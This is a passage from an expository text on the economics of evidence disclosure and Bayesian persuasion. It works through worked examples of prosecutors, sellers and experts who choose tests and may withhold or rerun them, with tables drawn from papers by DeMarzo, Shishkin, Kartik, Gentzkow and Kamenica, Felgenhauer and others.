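Dai and colleagues also mention two cases closer to their model, in which drug makers withheld or delayed unfavorable results. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) recounts that GlaxoSmithKline settled a lawsuit in 2004 over suppressed trial results showing that its antidepressant Paxil increased suicidal thoughts in children. Merck also drew criticism for withholding evidence that its painkiller Vioxx increased the risk of heart disease.

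Every trial that DeVito and colleagues counted was on the registry, so the registry figures don't measure secret trials. A doctor could look up an overdue trial, see that its results were missing and become suspicious. In the model, outsiders don't know that a secret experiment exists. The California study comes closer to measuring how many trials could stay hidden in this way. It found that investigators had registered only 64 percent of its trials in advance.

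## When an investigation may yield nothing to show

An investigation may produce nothing the sender can show. A lab may spoil a sample, or a trial may still be running when the regulator has to decide. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, describe a PhD student who sends a paper to a journal before looking for a job. If the journal asks her to revise and resubmit, she tells employers. If it rejects the paper, she can stay silent, and employers can't tell whether the paper was rejected, is still under review or was never submitted.

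In Ronald Dye's 1985 model, the sender has evidence only some of the time and can't prove when it has none. Unraveling then stops partway, because a sender with bad evidence can pretend to have none. Later work also lets the sender choose the test that might produce the evidence.

### The prosecutor with a missing result

Suppose the prosecutor runs one test, and it gives him a result he can show 80 percent of the time, whether or not the defendant is guilty. If he runs the usual test and shows only flags, 100 defendants divide like this:

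| | Guilty | Innocent | Probability of guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He shows a flag | 24 | 24 | 0.5 | Convict |
| He hides a clear result | 0 | 32 | | Acquit |
| He has no result | 6 | 14 | | Acquit |
| All silent cases together | 6 | 46 | 0.12 | Acquit |

He wins 0.8 × 0.6 = 48 percent of cases. He can't do better, because silence must lead to acquittal, just as it did when he sometimes had no test to run, so he can win only when he has a result to show. This holds whether he chooses the test in public or in secret, provided each flag comes with an exact certificate.

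With commitment, he could still win 60 percent. He would use a test that flags every guilty defendant and clears 5/7 of the innocent ones, and he would promise to hand over every clear result and keep quiet about flags:

| | Guilty | Innocent | Probability of guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He shows a clear result | 0 | 40 | 0 | Acquit |
| He withholds a flag | 24 | 16 | | Convict |
| He has no result | 6 | 14 | | Convict |
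| All silent cases together | 30 | 30 | 0.5 | Convict |

The prosecutor discloses so much evidence of innocence that his silence becomes incriminating, so he wins even the cases where his test produced nothing. Without a binding promise, he would rather hide the 40 results that clear defendants, and the plan fails as the informed prosecutor's did. The value of commitment here is 0.12, the difference between the two conviction rates. The plan also needs evidence to arrive at least 57 percent of the time, since he has to clear 40 of the 70 innocent defendants. If it arrives less often, commitment gains him nothing.

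A duty to report every result wouldn't close the gap. The judge would know that silence meant a missing result, so she would still put the probability of guilt at 0.3 and acquit, and the prosecutor would again win 48 percent of cases. A duty to report only results that help the defense, as in *Brady v. Maryland*, could close it, because it would enforce the part of the promise he wants to break. In one equilibrium, he then withholds all his flags and wins 60 percent. But this equilibrium is fragile, because he gains nothing by withholding a flag. If the judge expected him to show his flags, she would acquit whenever he was silent.

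### How secrecy determines the choice of test

The prosecutor cares only about whether the judge's belief reaches 0.5, whereas a seller usually benefits from any rise in the buyer's opinion. DeMarzo and colleagues study the seller's case. Suppose an owner wants to sell a firm that is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 million, and neither he nor the investors know its value. He can choose any test, but it produces a result only 80 percent of the time. Investors then pay what they expect the firm to be worth, given what he shows them.

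If investors can see which test he chose, he doesn't care which one it is. Their estimates are right on average, so the average price is $50 million after any test. He would also get $50 million on average under commitment or full disclosure, so he has nothing to gain from persuasion.

If he chooses in secret, he does care. Suppose investors expect a pass/fail test with a pass mark of $60 million. When he is silent, they allow for both a fail and a missing result. For a pass mark of x million, the price after silence, also in millions, is:

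(20 × 50 + 0.8x × x/2) / (20 + 0.8x)

With a pass mark of x, 20 of every 100 firms have no result and are worth $50 million on average, while 0.8x fail and are worth x/2 million dollars on average. If investors expect a pass mark of 60, the price after silence is $35.9 million. If the seller secretly uses a pass mark of 30.9 instead, he can show a pass 55 percent of the time and sell for $65.5 million. The rest of the time he stays silent, and investors still pay $35.9 million because they don't know he switched. His average price rises to $52.2 million. Had investors known, they would have paid only $30.9 million after silence, and his average would have stayed at $50 million.

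The owner can gain in this way whenever some other test would lead to a lower price after silence. In equilibrium, he therefore already uses the test and disclosure policy that make this price as low as possible. DeMarzo and colleagues call this the minimum principle and describe it as a broad generalization of unraveling. He still gets only $50 million on average, because investors correctly anticipate his choice.

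In the example, the price after silence is lowest, at $30.9 million, when it equals the pass mark. Raising the pass mark adds firms worth about as much as the pass mark to the silent group. These firms lower the price after silence if they are worth less than the group's average and raise it if they are worth more.

The principle leads sellers to choose more reliable and more informative tests, because these make silence more suspicious. *Information Transmission in Voluntary Disclosure Games* (Lichtig and Weksler, 2022) shows that in a general class of disclosure games, the receiver does better when the sender's evidence is more informative. But the owner gains nothing from detail about results he would show anyway. If the test measured the firm's exact value, the price after silence would still be $30.9 million, because he would hide the same results. If the exact test costs more or fails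 more often, he will choose the pass/fail test.

### Why a higher pass mark would help

Investors learn little from a test with a pass mark of $30.9 million, because a firm worth $32 million and one worth $95 million both sell for $65.5 million. DeMarzo and colleagues measure how informative a test is by the average squared difference between price and value. By this measure, prices in the example account for 35 percent of the variation in value, compared with 62 percent if the owner used the exact test.

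The best single pass mark is halfway between the price after a pass and the price after silence, because each firm then belongs to the group whose price is closer to its value. In the example, this mark is about $57 million, and with it prices account for 51 percent of the variation. A regulator can get the owner to use this mark by banning lower ones. The owner will choose the lowest mark allowed, because any higher one would raise the price after silence further.

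The regulator's benchmark is the most informative pass mark, not the commitment payoff. A more informative test leaves the owner's average price unchanged. In the basic model, investors don't gain either, because they compete away any surplus. The regulation is therefore worthwhile only if accurate prices have another use. DeMarzo and colleagues give the example of a manager who uses an employee's report to decide how much to invest in a project.

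Secrecy also makes owners pay for tests that don't benefit them on average. The owner wouldn't pay for a test if investors could see whether he ran one. If they can't see but expect him to run one, he will pay up to $19.1 million to avoid staying silent and selling for $30.9 million. When the test costs at least $10 million, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody expects a test and he doesn't run one. DeMarzo and colleagues also find that when testing costs vary between sellers, a somewhat higher minimum standard can make the market better informed while fewer sellers pay for tests.

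### Why senders choose pass/fail tests

A pass/fail test is only one of several equilibrium choices for the owner, but other senders strictly prefer such a test. In Shishkin's model, the sender has a project of unknown quality, and the receiver accepts it if its expected quality exceeds the value of an alternative that only the receiver knows. The sender cares only about getting the project accepted. Most alternatives have similar values, so the chance of acceptance follows an S-shaped curve, rising faster and faster as expected quality improves, then more and more slowly.

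Shishkin gives the example of an entrepreneur looking for an investor. Before a test, she may want the investor to see every result, because even evidence of fairly low quality leaves her some chance of funding. But once she has a bad result, she would rather pretend to have none.

If the investigation always produces evidence, she can't pretend it found nothing. Others would take her silence as a sign of bad results, so she discloses what she finds and gets the same payoff as she would with commitment, whether she chooses the test in public or in secret. Her best test reports low quality exactly and gives all high-quality projects the same pass, because she gains by separating better projects from worse ones where her payoff curve is getting steeper and by averaging them where it is flattening out.

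In Shishkin's example, quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the alternative has a triangular distribution that peaks at 0.6. With commitment and evidence that always arrives, the test reports exact quality below 0.35 and gives a pass above that, and the investor accepts 50.2 percent of projects. If evidence arrives 80 percent of the time, the entrepreneur hides every result below 0.31. Her best test still reports exact quality between 0.31 and 0.35 and gives a pass above 0.35, but the acceptance rate falls to 46.0 percent. It would have been 48.5 percent if she had to report her results, so unlike the prosecutor, she is worse off for being free to withhold them.

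The less often evidence arrives, the less suspicious silence is, so she would hide more of the exact results. When evidence arrives less than about 72 percent of the time, she would hide every exact result below 0.35, and the test reports only a pass or a fail. She would hide bad results, so more detail about them wouldn't help her, and more detail about good results would hurt her because she gains by averaging them.

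Shishkin proves that such a cutoff exists for any S-shaped curve of this kind, although it can be zero. Below it, the sender's test is equivalent to a pass/fail test, apart from detail about results that the receiver never sees. The pass mark depends on whether the choice is public. In the example, it changes as follows:

| How often evidence arrives | Pass mark, public choice | Pass mark, secret choice |
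|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 50 percent | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| 80 percent | 0.35, with exact results from 0.31 | The same |

When evidence arrives half the time, the investor infers a quality of about 0.41 from silence. A project that only just fails is worse than that, so raising the pass mark makes silence look worse. If the investor can see the test, this effect leads the entrepreneur to choose a lower pass mark than she would if the test were hidden. She lowers it further if evidence arrives less often, to make up for the passes she can't show.

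If the investor can't see the test, changing the pass mark doesn't change how he interprets silence. When evidence rarely arrives, he doesn't hold silence against her much, so she loses little by staying silent after a fail and can raise the pass mark to make a pass more impressive. As evidence arrives more reliably, silence looks worse and she lowers the pass mark.

When evidence is reliable enough, the test she would choose in public also makes silence look as bad as possible, so by the minimum principle she has no reason to switch to another test in secret. If she could publicly choose the test's reliability, she would make it perfect and get her commitment payoff. Shishkin notes that when the test is secret, she might do better with less reliable evidence, but he leaves open when this happens.

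### Experts who invest in evidence they can hide

So far the sender has had no control over how often evidence arrives. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) studies experts who can invest in making it arrive more often but can't redesign the test. Each expert's payoff rises or falls in proportion to the decision maker's belief, depending on which side the expert is on. The benchmark is what the decision maker would learn from a single expert.

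To see how one expert affects another, suppose a judge awards damages in proportion to the probability that a defendant is liable. That probability starts at 0.5. The claimant's lawyer investigates and finds conclusive proof, one way or the other, half the time. She shows proof that the defendant is liable and hides proof that he isn't. The judge can't see how much she has invested in the investigation. When she is silent, the judge puts the probability of liability at 1/3, so proof of liability raises it by 2/3, to 1.

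Now suppose the defendant's lawyer also investigates and finds proof half the time. If both lawyers are silent, either could be hiding something, and the judge's probability of liability stays at 0.5. Proof of liability raises that probability by only 0.5, so the claimant's lawyer has less reason to look for it. A second lawyer for the claimant would reduce the first lawyer's incentive even more. If she failed to prove liability, he might still prove it, so the judge's probability would average 0.6 without her proof, and she would gain only 0.4 by having it.

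A lawyer who has found proof of liability knows that if she stays silent, the judge will underestimate the chance of liability. She expects what others disclose, or fail to disclose, to raise that estimate on average. The others make no difference if she shows the proof, so they reduce only what she loses by not having it. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* by Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) proves the general principle, which is roughly that when two people have different priors, each expects a more informative experiment to bring the other's belief closer to their own prior.

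When one expert invests more, the others therefore want to invest less, and an extra expert can leave the decision maker worse off. For example, suppose it costs a lawyer 0.2p + 0.125p² of the full award to find proof with probability p. A claimant's lawyer working alone will invest until she is certain to find it, because whatever level of investment the judge expects, a little more is worth more to her than it costs. Her silence then shows that the defendant isn't liable, so the judge always learns the truth.

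If the defendant's lawyer has the same costs, there is an equilibrium in which each lawyer finds proof with probability p = 0.2. The judge's belief stays at 0.5 when both are silent, so raising p is worth only 0.25 per unit, which equals the marginal cost at p = 0.2. The judge learns the truth in only 20 percent of cases. There are also equilibria in which only one lawyer investigates, so the harm isn't certain. But the result contrasts with the earlier criminal case, in which the lawyers chose free tests in public and competition revealed everything.

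A duty to report everything would make matters worse here. The claimant's lawyer would expect half the full award on average whatever she did, so she wouldn't pay to investigate, and the judge would learn nothing. An earlier paper, *Investment in Concealable Information* (Xu and Suen, 2012), pointed out that a sender who must reveal everything has no incentive to collect information. It also found that lowering the sender's cost of concealing evidence increases investment and can lead to more information being revealed. These arguments all depend on payoffs being proportional to belief. The prosecutor, by contrast, would investigate even under a duty to report, because he never wins without evidence.

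According to *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026), adding other experts leads a sender to disclose less of its evidence if disclosing is costly, but more if concealing is costly. When disclosing is costly, the decision maker can be worse off with more senders, even if the senders have opposing interests.

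## When investigation and precision cost something

Most of the senders so far could investigate for free. Real tests cost money, and more precise ones usually cost more. This cost can change which experiment a sender chooses, and it can stop the sender from secretly running another one after a bad result.

### Paying for precision

Suppose again that the judge sees which test the prosecutor chooses, but tests that reveal more now cost the prosecutor more. One measure of how much a test reveals is the variance of the posterior, its average squared distance from the prior. For the usual test, which leaves the posterior at 0 or 0.5, the variance is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.06. It is 0.21 for a test that reveals the whole truth and 0 for one that reveals nothing. Let the cost be c times the variance, on a scale where a conviction is worth 1.

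Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013), in *Costly Persuasion*, showed that the graph of the sender's payoff still solves the problem when costs take a form like this. The sender subtracts the cost from the payoff at each posterior, then takes the concave envelope as before. If v(q) is the prosecutor's payoff when the posterior is q, the adjusted payoff is:

v(q) − c(q − 0.3)²

The height of its envelope at 0.3 is the most he can get after paying for the test.

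He still wants a flag to leave the posterior at exactly 0.5, because a stronger flag would cost more and appear less often. But he can save money on the clear results. If a clear result leaves the posterior at a, flags appear with probability (0.3 − a) / (0.5 − a), and the variance is 0.2 × (0.3 − a). His net payoff is therefore:

(0.3 − a) / (0.5 − a) − 0.2c(0.3 − a)

This is highest at a = 0.5 − 1/√c when c is between 4 and 25, which keeps a between 0 and 0.3. He then wins with probability 1 − 0.2√c, and his net payoff is the square of that probability. When c is below 4, the formula gives a negative number, so he sets a at 0 and runs the usual test. When c is above 25, no test is worth its cost.

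| c | Posterior after a clear result | Probability of conviction | Cost of the test | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.17 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 25 or more | No test | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When c is 9, the test flags 20 guilty and 20 innocent defendants out of 100. It clears 50 innocent defendants but also 10 guilty ones, whom the free test would have flagged. The judge gets 70 verdicts right, as she would with free tests or by acquitting everyone. More expensive tests hurt only the prosecutor, because the judge gained nothing from the cheap ones.

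### Which costs fit the method

The method needs a cost that can be divided among the possible posteriors. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that an experiment's cost is proportional to the expected reduction in uncertainty. Their measure of uncertainty can be any concave function of beliefs, which guarantees that information never increases uncertainty on average. The variance cost is one example. If uncertainty is q(1 − q), which is highest at even odds and 0 at certainty, its expected reduction equals the variance of the posterior.

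Their leading example is entropy, a measure from information theory that equals −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) when there are two states. With an entropy cost, the judge is never left certain of innocence, even if tests are only slightly costly, because the marginal cost of reducing doubt rises without limit as doubt approaches zero. With the variance cost, the prosecutor keeps choosing tests that can leave the judge certain of innocence until c reaches 4.

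Some plausible measures of a test's cost don't match how much the test reduces uncertainty. Suppose there are two states, and a test's cost is the sum of its chances of being right in each. A test that always gives the same answer is always right in one state and never right in the other, so it would cost 1 even though it reduces no uncertainty.

A flat fee for any informative test doesn't fit either, but the prosecutor can handle it separately. His best payoff when tests are free is 0.6, so he runs the usual test if the fee is below that. Felgenhauer also notes that the original results still hold when costs are constant and low.

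Measuring the cost of an investigation is more complicated when people start with different priors. A drug trial uses the same staff and equipment whatever doctors already believe about the drug. But if its cost depended on the reduction in uncertainty from their current prior, the cost of the same trial would change as they learned more. Gentzkow and Kamenica therefore measure the reduction from a fixed reference belief. A result that moves someone from 0.3 to 0.5 would move someone who started at 0.5 to 0.7, so each posterior from one starting point corresponds to exactly one posterior from the other. The cost can therefore still be plotted on the original graph.

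The conversion must also account for people with different priors assigning different probabilities to the same result. The formula in the 2013 manuscript omits this adjustment, although the theorem holds once it is included. In the prosecutor example, with an entropy cost weighted by 2, the manuscript gives a conviction rate of 43 percent and a posterior of 0.15 after a result that clears the defendant. Recalculating with the natural logarithms and even-odds reference belief it specifies gives about 46 percent and 0.13. The printed figures match a calculation that measures entropy in bits from the prior of 0.3.

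### Who loses when information becomes dearer

A higher cost can never raise the sender's net payoff, and Gentzkow and Kamenica show that it can't raise the sender's payoff before costs either. The receiver's payoff can rise or fall. If the two sides want the same thing, she loses when the sender investigates less. But Gentzkow and Kamenica construct an example in which she gains, because a small cost leads the sender to reveal something about a question that matters more to the receiver. Raising the cost never makes the sender's best experiment strictly more informative, but it may change what the experiment is informative about.

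A duty to report is still unnecessary when tests are costly. The prosecutor has already paid for the test when he decides what to show the judge, so its cost doesn't affect what he wants to disclose. Gentzkow and Kamenica show that mandatory and voluntary disclosure remain equivalent when experiments are costly, provided the receiver has a single best action at every belief. The judge has two best verdicts at a belief of exactly 0.5, but the equivalence still holds if she breaks the tie in the prosecutor's favor.

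If the prosecutor can run only one test and has an exact certificate for its result, he doesn't need the judge to see which test he chooses either. She acquits if he stays silent, whichever test he secretly ran, so each test gives him the same net payoff as it would if he chose it publicly.

But if she has to pay to read the certificate, persuasion fails, as it did when tests were free. Felgenhauer shows that the argument still holds when more informative tests cost more.

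### When a second try costs something

Now suppose the prosecutor tests in secret and can repeat a test as often as he likes, but pays a fee k for each run. The judge sees only an exact certificate for each result he shows her.

If the usual test comes back clear, he knows the defendant is innocent, but another run would still produce a flag with probability 3/7. When the fee is above 3/7, another run costs more than it is worth, so he stops. The judge can work this out and convicts on a flag. The commitment outcome therefore survives if the fee is also below 0.6, which makes the first run worthwhile. At a fee of 0.5, for example, he wins 60 percent of cases and has a net payoff of 0.1.

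If the fee were lower, he would keep running the usual test on an innocent defendant until he got a flag. Every defendant would end up with one, so the judge would ignore flags. He would therefore need a stricter test that he wouldn't want to repeat.

Felgenhauer describes the solution from Felgenhauer and Loerke, whose model has a similar structure. In the equilibrium that is best for the sender, it runs a single test that is always favorable in the good state and is favorable in the bad state with a probability equal to the fee. A second run would then be worth exactly what it cost, so the sender has no reason to try again. Felgenhauer's version of the model starts from even odds, but the same calculation works with a prior of 0.3:

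| Fee per run | Innocent defendants flagged | Posterior after a flag | Probability of conviction | Correct verdicts per 100 cases | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 70 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0.59 | 0.51 | 79 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.37 | 93 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.98 | 0.31 | 99 | 0.30 |

In the last three rows, the prosecutor breaks even on innocent defendants because he wins those cases just often enough to offset the cost of testing. His net payoff comes entirely from guilty defendants and equals 0.3 × (1 − k).

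These rows match Felgenhauer and Loerke's finding that secret testing leads to less persuasion and better evidence than public testing. The finding depends on the fee being low enough to make reruns tempting. In the first row, the fee deters reruns, so secrecy makes no difference.

A low testing fee helps the judge here because it forces the prosecutor to use a stricter test, but it would help the judge much more if he had to test in public. With a fee of 0.1, a single public test would give him a net payoff of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, compared with 0.27 when he can test again in secret. He would like to give up the ability to rerun tests, even though he never uses it in equilibrium.

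Felgenhauer and Loerke also find that the receiver makes better decisions as the sender's stakes rise. In the courtroom, doubling the value of a conviction has the same effect on the prosecutor's incentives as halving the fee. A more ambitious prosecutor would be more tempted to rerun a test, so the judge needs stricter evidence from him.

The fee deters reruns by giving the prosecutor a reason to stop. A limit on the number of runs works differently. In Arieli and Stewart's model, hidden reruns are free but limited in number, and the prosecutor can still get his full commitment payoff.

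There are other equilibria. With a fee of 0.1, the judge could insist on conclusive proof of guilt, and the prosecutor would then pay for a test that reveals the truth. His net payoff would be 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. He can guarantee himself at least this much as long as the judge believes conclusive proof.

### Worthless tests among the good ones

A prosecutor who can run more tests in secret can persuade even a judge who must pay to learn how good a test is. Felgenhauer works out how each behaves in this case.

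Suppose an informative test costs the prosecutor 0.1 per run, a worthless one that always flags costs him 0.05, and a check costs the judge 0.04 when a correct verdict is worth 1 to her. There is an equilibrium in which:

- The prosecutor first runs the test that flags every guilty defendant and 10 percent of innocent ones.
- After a clear result, he runs the worthless test about 2.4 percent of the time and shows her its flag.
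- The judge checks 95 percent of the flags he shows her and convicts without checking the rest.

Out of 100 defendants, the informative test flags 37 and the worthless test flags between one and two. About 4 percent of flags are therefore worthless, and checking one of these keeps her from convicting someone who is certainly innocent. A check is therefore worth 0.04, exactly what it costs her. The prosecutor wins with a worthless flag only when she doesn't check, which happens 5 percent of the time, so the worthless test also gains him exactly what it costs him.

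His net payoff is still 0.27, the same as if the judge could read certificates for free, and she bears the cost of checking. Felgenhauer proves that in every equilibrium with persuasion, the sender sometimes shows results from worthless experiments. If the sender never did, the receiver would stop checking, and the sender would then run only worthless experiments.

### When the sender cannot redesign the test

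In the examples so far, the prosecutor could always choose a stricter test. Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014), in *Strategic Private Experimentation*, study a sender whose tests all have the same accuracy. The sender pays for each test, sees the result, and decides whether to run another. The receiver sees only the results the sender discloses, so she can ask for more favorable results but not for a better test.

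Suppose every test is right 7 times out of 8, whether or not the defendant is guilty, and costs 0.05. A prosecutor who knew the defendant was innocent would need eight tests on average to get an incriminating result, at a total cost of 0.4. He would keep testing until he got one if it won him a conviction worth 1. The judge therefore learns nothing from one incriminating result, though taken at face value it would raise the probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.75. She learns nothing from two either, because getting them would cost him only 0.8 on average.

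Finding three incriminating results would cost 1.2 on average, which is more than a conviction is worth. If the judge requires three, the prosecutor still starts testing. He gives up if the first two tests exonerate the defendant, because he then thinks guilt is too unlikely to justify the expense. Once he has one incriminating result, he keeps going until he has three, whatever else he finds, because he has already paid for the first and finding two more costs at most 0.8 on average.

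The judge learns only from the fact that the prosecutor didn't give up at the start. Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor gets three incriminating results for about 29.5 who are guilty and 16.4 who are innocent. The probability of guilt is therefore 64 percent, although three such results taken at face value would imply more than 99 percent.

She could also require four. This table compares the results:

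| Incriminating results required | Probability of guilt when he has them | Probability of conviction | Correct verdicts per 100 cases | Prosecutor's net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 83 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 93 | 0.16 |

When the judge requires four, the prosecutor gives up if the first result is exonerating, and may also give up later. About 4 guilty defendants in 100 go free, compared with fewer than one when she requires three, but she convicts far fewer innocent ones. The judge prefers to require four, and the prosecutor prefers three. Both requirements are equilibria, and Felgenhauer and Schulte show that every whole number between the lowest and highest workable requirements is also an equilibrium.

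They also show that for any equilibrium with persuasion, there is another, at least as good for both sides, in which the judge ignores exonerating results and convicts when there are enough incriminating ones.

### Why rich senders need more evidence

If the cost of a test falls from 0.05 to 0.025, the judge must require at least six incriminating results instead of three. With six, the prosecutor gives up in the same cases as before, so the judge ends up equally well informed. The extra evidence only offsets the lower cost. Doubling the value of a conviction would have the same effect as halving the cost of a test.

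Felgenhauer and Schulte use this to explain why a small environmental group can be more persuasive than a large company with identical evidence. The company has more at stake, so it would have kept looking longer after unfavorable results. The explanation holds even if the company is just as honest as the group, since neither side can fabricate evidence.

In their model, persuasion with tests of this kind is impossible if the tests are free, because the sender would always reach whatever number of favorable results the receiver required. If the sender can instead design its own test, it can still use one that never flags an innocent defendant, and repeating that test can't produce false evidence.

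A limit on how much evidence the sender can present can also make that evidence unconvincing. If court rules allowed only two test results in the example above, where each test costs 0.05, the judge could never trust them and the prosecutor would win no cases. Raising the cost to 0.2 per test would solve the problem, because the prosecutor would then run one test and give up if it exonerated the defendant. A single incriminating result would mean a 75 percent probability of guilt, and he would win 35 percent of cases.

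Felgenhauer and Schulte apply this to academic journals, which have limited space. Restrictions on acceptable methods make favorable results harder to find, so the results that appear are worth more. They suggest this may be why researchers often resist new methods, even when those methods are better at face value. They also predict that cheaper computing would lead editors to demand more robustness checks. This fits the growth they note in *Econometrica*, a leading economics journal, where the average article went from about 19 pages in 1985 to 37 in 2009 and appendices went from 6 to 21 percent of its length. But papers could have become longer for many other reasons.

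The argument changes if a journal is equally willing to publish either answer to a question. A researcher can then collect results until enough of them support one answer, and argue for that answer. The evidence is informative even if the researcher never gives up, because the true answer is more likely to reach enough support first. The editor therefore doesn't need testing to be expensive, and lower costs make researchers more willing to start.

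### When a duty to report stops the testing

A duty to report can stop some senders from testing at all, as it did with the claimant's lawyer. It also stops the owner selling a firm worth from $0 to $100 million, who would pay up to $19.1 million for a secret test when investors expected one.

If the law makes a seller report any result he gets, he averages $50 million before costs whether or not he tests, so he won't pay for a test. Since no seller tests, the law doesn't lead any of them to reveal bad news.

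The owner benefits from this duty. If the test costs $5 million, he nets $45 million on average without the duty and $50 million with it.

Whether society benefits depends on what people would do with the information. If the test only affects who pays what for the firm, paying for it is wasteful and the duty prevents the waste. But suppose a test result would let the new owners run the firm better, adding $8 million to its value. Since the test works 80 percent of the time, it is worth $6.4 million on average. If competition among investors raises the price by the full gain, a seller with the duty tests exactly when the cost is below $6.4 million, which is the right decision. Without the duty, he would test at a cost of $9 million even if nobody could use the result.

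The duty to disclose test results does harm when the benefits of testing go to someone other than the seller or the buyer. If the test would reveal a danger to the firm's neighbors, for example, the price may not reflect what they would gain from knowing about it. The seller would then ignore that gain and might not test. A law requiring him both to test and to report would avoid this, but it would also force sellers to pay for useless tests.

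The same issue arises when the sender chooses how much to investigate. Felgenhauer and Schulte discuss a 2009 model by Henry, in which the sender decides in advance how many experiments to run. The receiver can work out how many the sender would choose, so she treats missing results as bad ones. The sender therefore reveals everything. A sender that cares only about average beliefs, as the owner does, would pay for experiments only to avoid seeming to hide something. A duty to report would remove that reason to run them.

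Under a duty to report, the prosecutor still tests, but he may use a less accurate test. Suppose he can test repeatedly in secret for a fee of 0.1 per run. Without the duty, his best equilibrium uses a test that flags only 10 percent of innocent defendants, and the judge gets 93 of 100 verdicts right. If he had to report every run, she would no longer worry about hidden results and would convict on a flag from the usual test. His net payoff would rise from 0.27 to 0.5, but she would get only 70 verdicts right.

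## When the sender already knows something before choosing the test

The equivalence between commitment and voluntary disclosure assumes that the sender initially knows no more than the receiver. But a prosecutor often hears things he can't bring into court, and a drug maker learns from animal studies before it registers a trial. The choice of test then becomes evidence too, because the receiver can use it to infer what the sender already knew.

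### A hopeful and a doubtful prosecutor

Suppose an informant talks to the prosecutor in private. In half of all cases this leaves the prosecutor hopeful, with a probability of guilt of 0.4. In the other half it leaves him doubtful, at 0.2. The judge knows these odds but not what he heard, so she starts at 0.3, and he can't prove what he heard. He then chooses a free test in public. For tests that flag every guilty defendant, the numbers are:

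| Innocent defendants flagged | Lowest belief, before the result, at which a flag convicts | Hopeful prosecutor wins | Doubtful prosecutor wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.2 | 55% | 40% | 47.5% |
| 3/7 | 0.3 | 66% | 54% | 60% |
| 2/3 | 0.4 | 80% | 73% | 77% |

If the judge knew what the prosecutor had heard, a hopeful prosecutor would use the test in the last row and win 80 percent of cases, while a doubtful one would use the test in the first row and win 40 percent. The average is again 60 percent. When the judge doesn't know, the doubtful prosecutor would copy the hopeful one's test and win 73 percent of cases. The hopeful prosecutor could deter him only by using a test at least as strict as the one in the first row, but would then lose the benefit of being hopeful.

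Now suppose both choose the usual test, in the middle row. The judge learns nothing from the choice, so she convicts on a flag and they win 60 percent of cases on average. Whether this is stable depends on how she would read an unexpected test:

- If she takes any other test as a sign of doubt, a flag convicts only if the test is as strict as the first row's. Both prosecutors would lose by switching, so they stay with the usual test.
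- If she takes a laxer test as a sign of hope, both would switch to the test in the last row. The probability of guilt after a flag would then be only 0.39, so she couldn't go on reading the test this way.

The commitment payoff is therefore still possible, but the prosecutor can no longer guarantee it. If the judge expects the strictest of the three tests and reads anything laxer as a sign of doubt, both kinds choose that test and win only 47.5 percent on average. In general, if the doubtful prosecutor's belief is ℓ and the hopeful one's is below 0.5, they can be sure of an average of only

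0.3 + 0.7 × ℓ / (1 − ℓ)

This is 0.6 when the prosecutor knows nothing (ℓ = 0.3) and falls to 0.3 as ℓ approaches 0. The judge can gain from the prosecutor's knowledge. With the strictest test she gets 82.5 verdicts in 100 right, compared with 70 under the usual one.

### A test that only the hopeful would choose

Economists often narrow down such equilibria with the D1 criterion. Roughly, the receiver shouldn't attribute an unexpected choice to one kind of sender if another kind would gain from it under a wider range of receiver beliefs.

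For example, suppose both prosecutors use a test that flags 90 percent of guilty defendants and 38.6 percent of innocent ones. A flag leaves the judge's posterior probability of guilt at 0.5, and the hopeful prosecutor wins 59.1 percent of cases while the doubtful one wins 48.9 percent. If the judge would also convict on flags from a test that catches every guilty defendant and a third of the innocent ones, switching to it would give the hopeful prosecutor 60 percent and the doubtful one 46.7 percent. Only the hopeful prosecutor would gain, because he expects more guilty defendants. The judge should therefore infer that a prosecutor who switches is hopeful, and convict on a flag. This gives the hopeful prosecutor a reason to switch, which breaks the equilibrium.

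The usual test is safe from this because it already flags every guilty defendant. Jiang (2024), in *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender*, shows that when tests are free and the receiver has two actions, the D1 criterion leaves a range of equilibria in which every type of sender chooses the same test. In the example, the tests in these equilibria flag every guilty defendant and between 1/4 and 3/7 of innocent ones. The commitment payoff is therefore only one of the outcomes the criterion allows.

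The result is different when every small rise in the receiver's belief benefits the sender. Hedlund (2017), in *Bayesian persuasion by a privately informed sender*, finds that under the D1 criterion, either the choice of test reveals what the sender knew or the test itself reveals the state. Hedlund's earlier version, *Bayesian signaling* (2014), explains why in a setting with two states and two kinds of sender. If both kinds choose the same test and it doesn't fully reveal the state, there is a more precise test that only the sender with good news would want to switch to.

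One of Hedlund's examples is a software firm that offers a free trial. Suppose the firm privately puts the probability that its product is good at either 0.2 or 0.4, each equally likely. Its payoff is q(2 − q), where q is the probability customers assign to the product being good after any trial. This payoff is concave, so a firm that knew no more than its customers would offer no trial and earn 0.51. If customers could see what the firm knew, it would also offer no trial, and would earn 0.36 when the probability was 0.2 and 0.64 when it was 0.4.

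When only the firm knows whether it has reason to be confident in its product, a confident firm has to offer a trial that a doubtful one wouldn't copy. The best such trial for the confident firm passes every good product and about 23 percent of bad ones. Customers infer from the offer that the firm is confident. After that, a pass raises their probability that the product is good to 0.74, and a fail lowers it to 0. A doubtful firm would earn 0.36 by copying the offer, the same as it gets with no trial. The confident firm earns 0.50, so the average across the two is 0.43, below the commitment payoff of 0.51. Customers gain because they learn both what the firm knew and the trial result.

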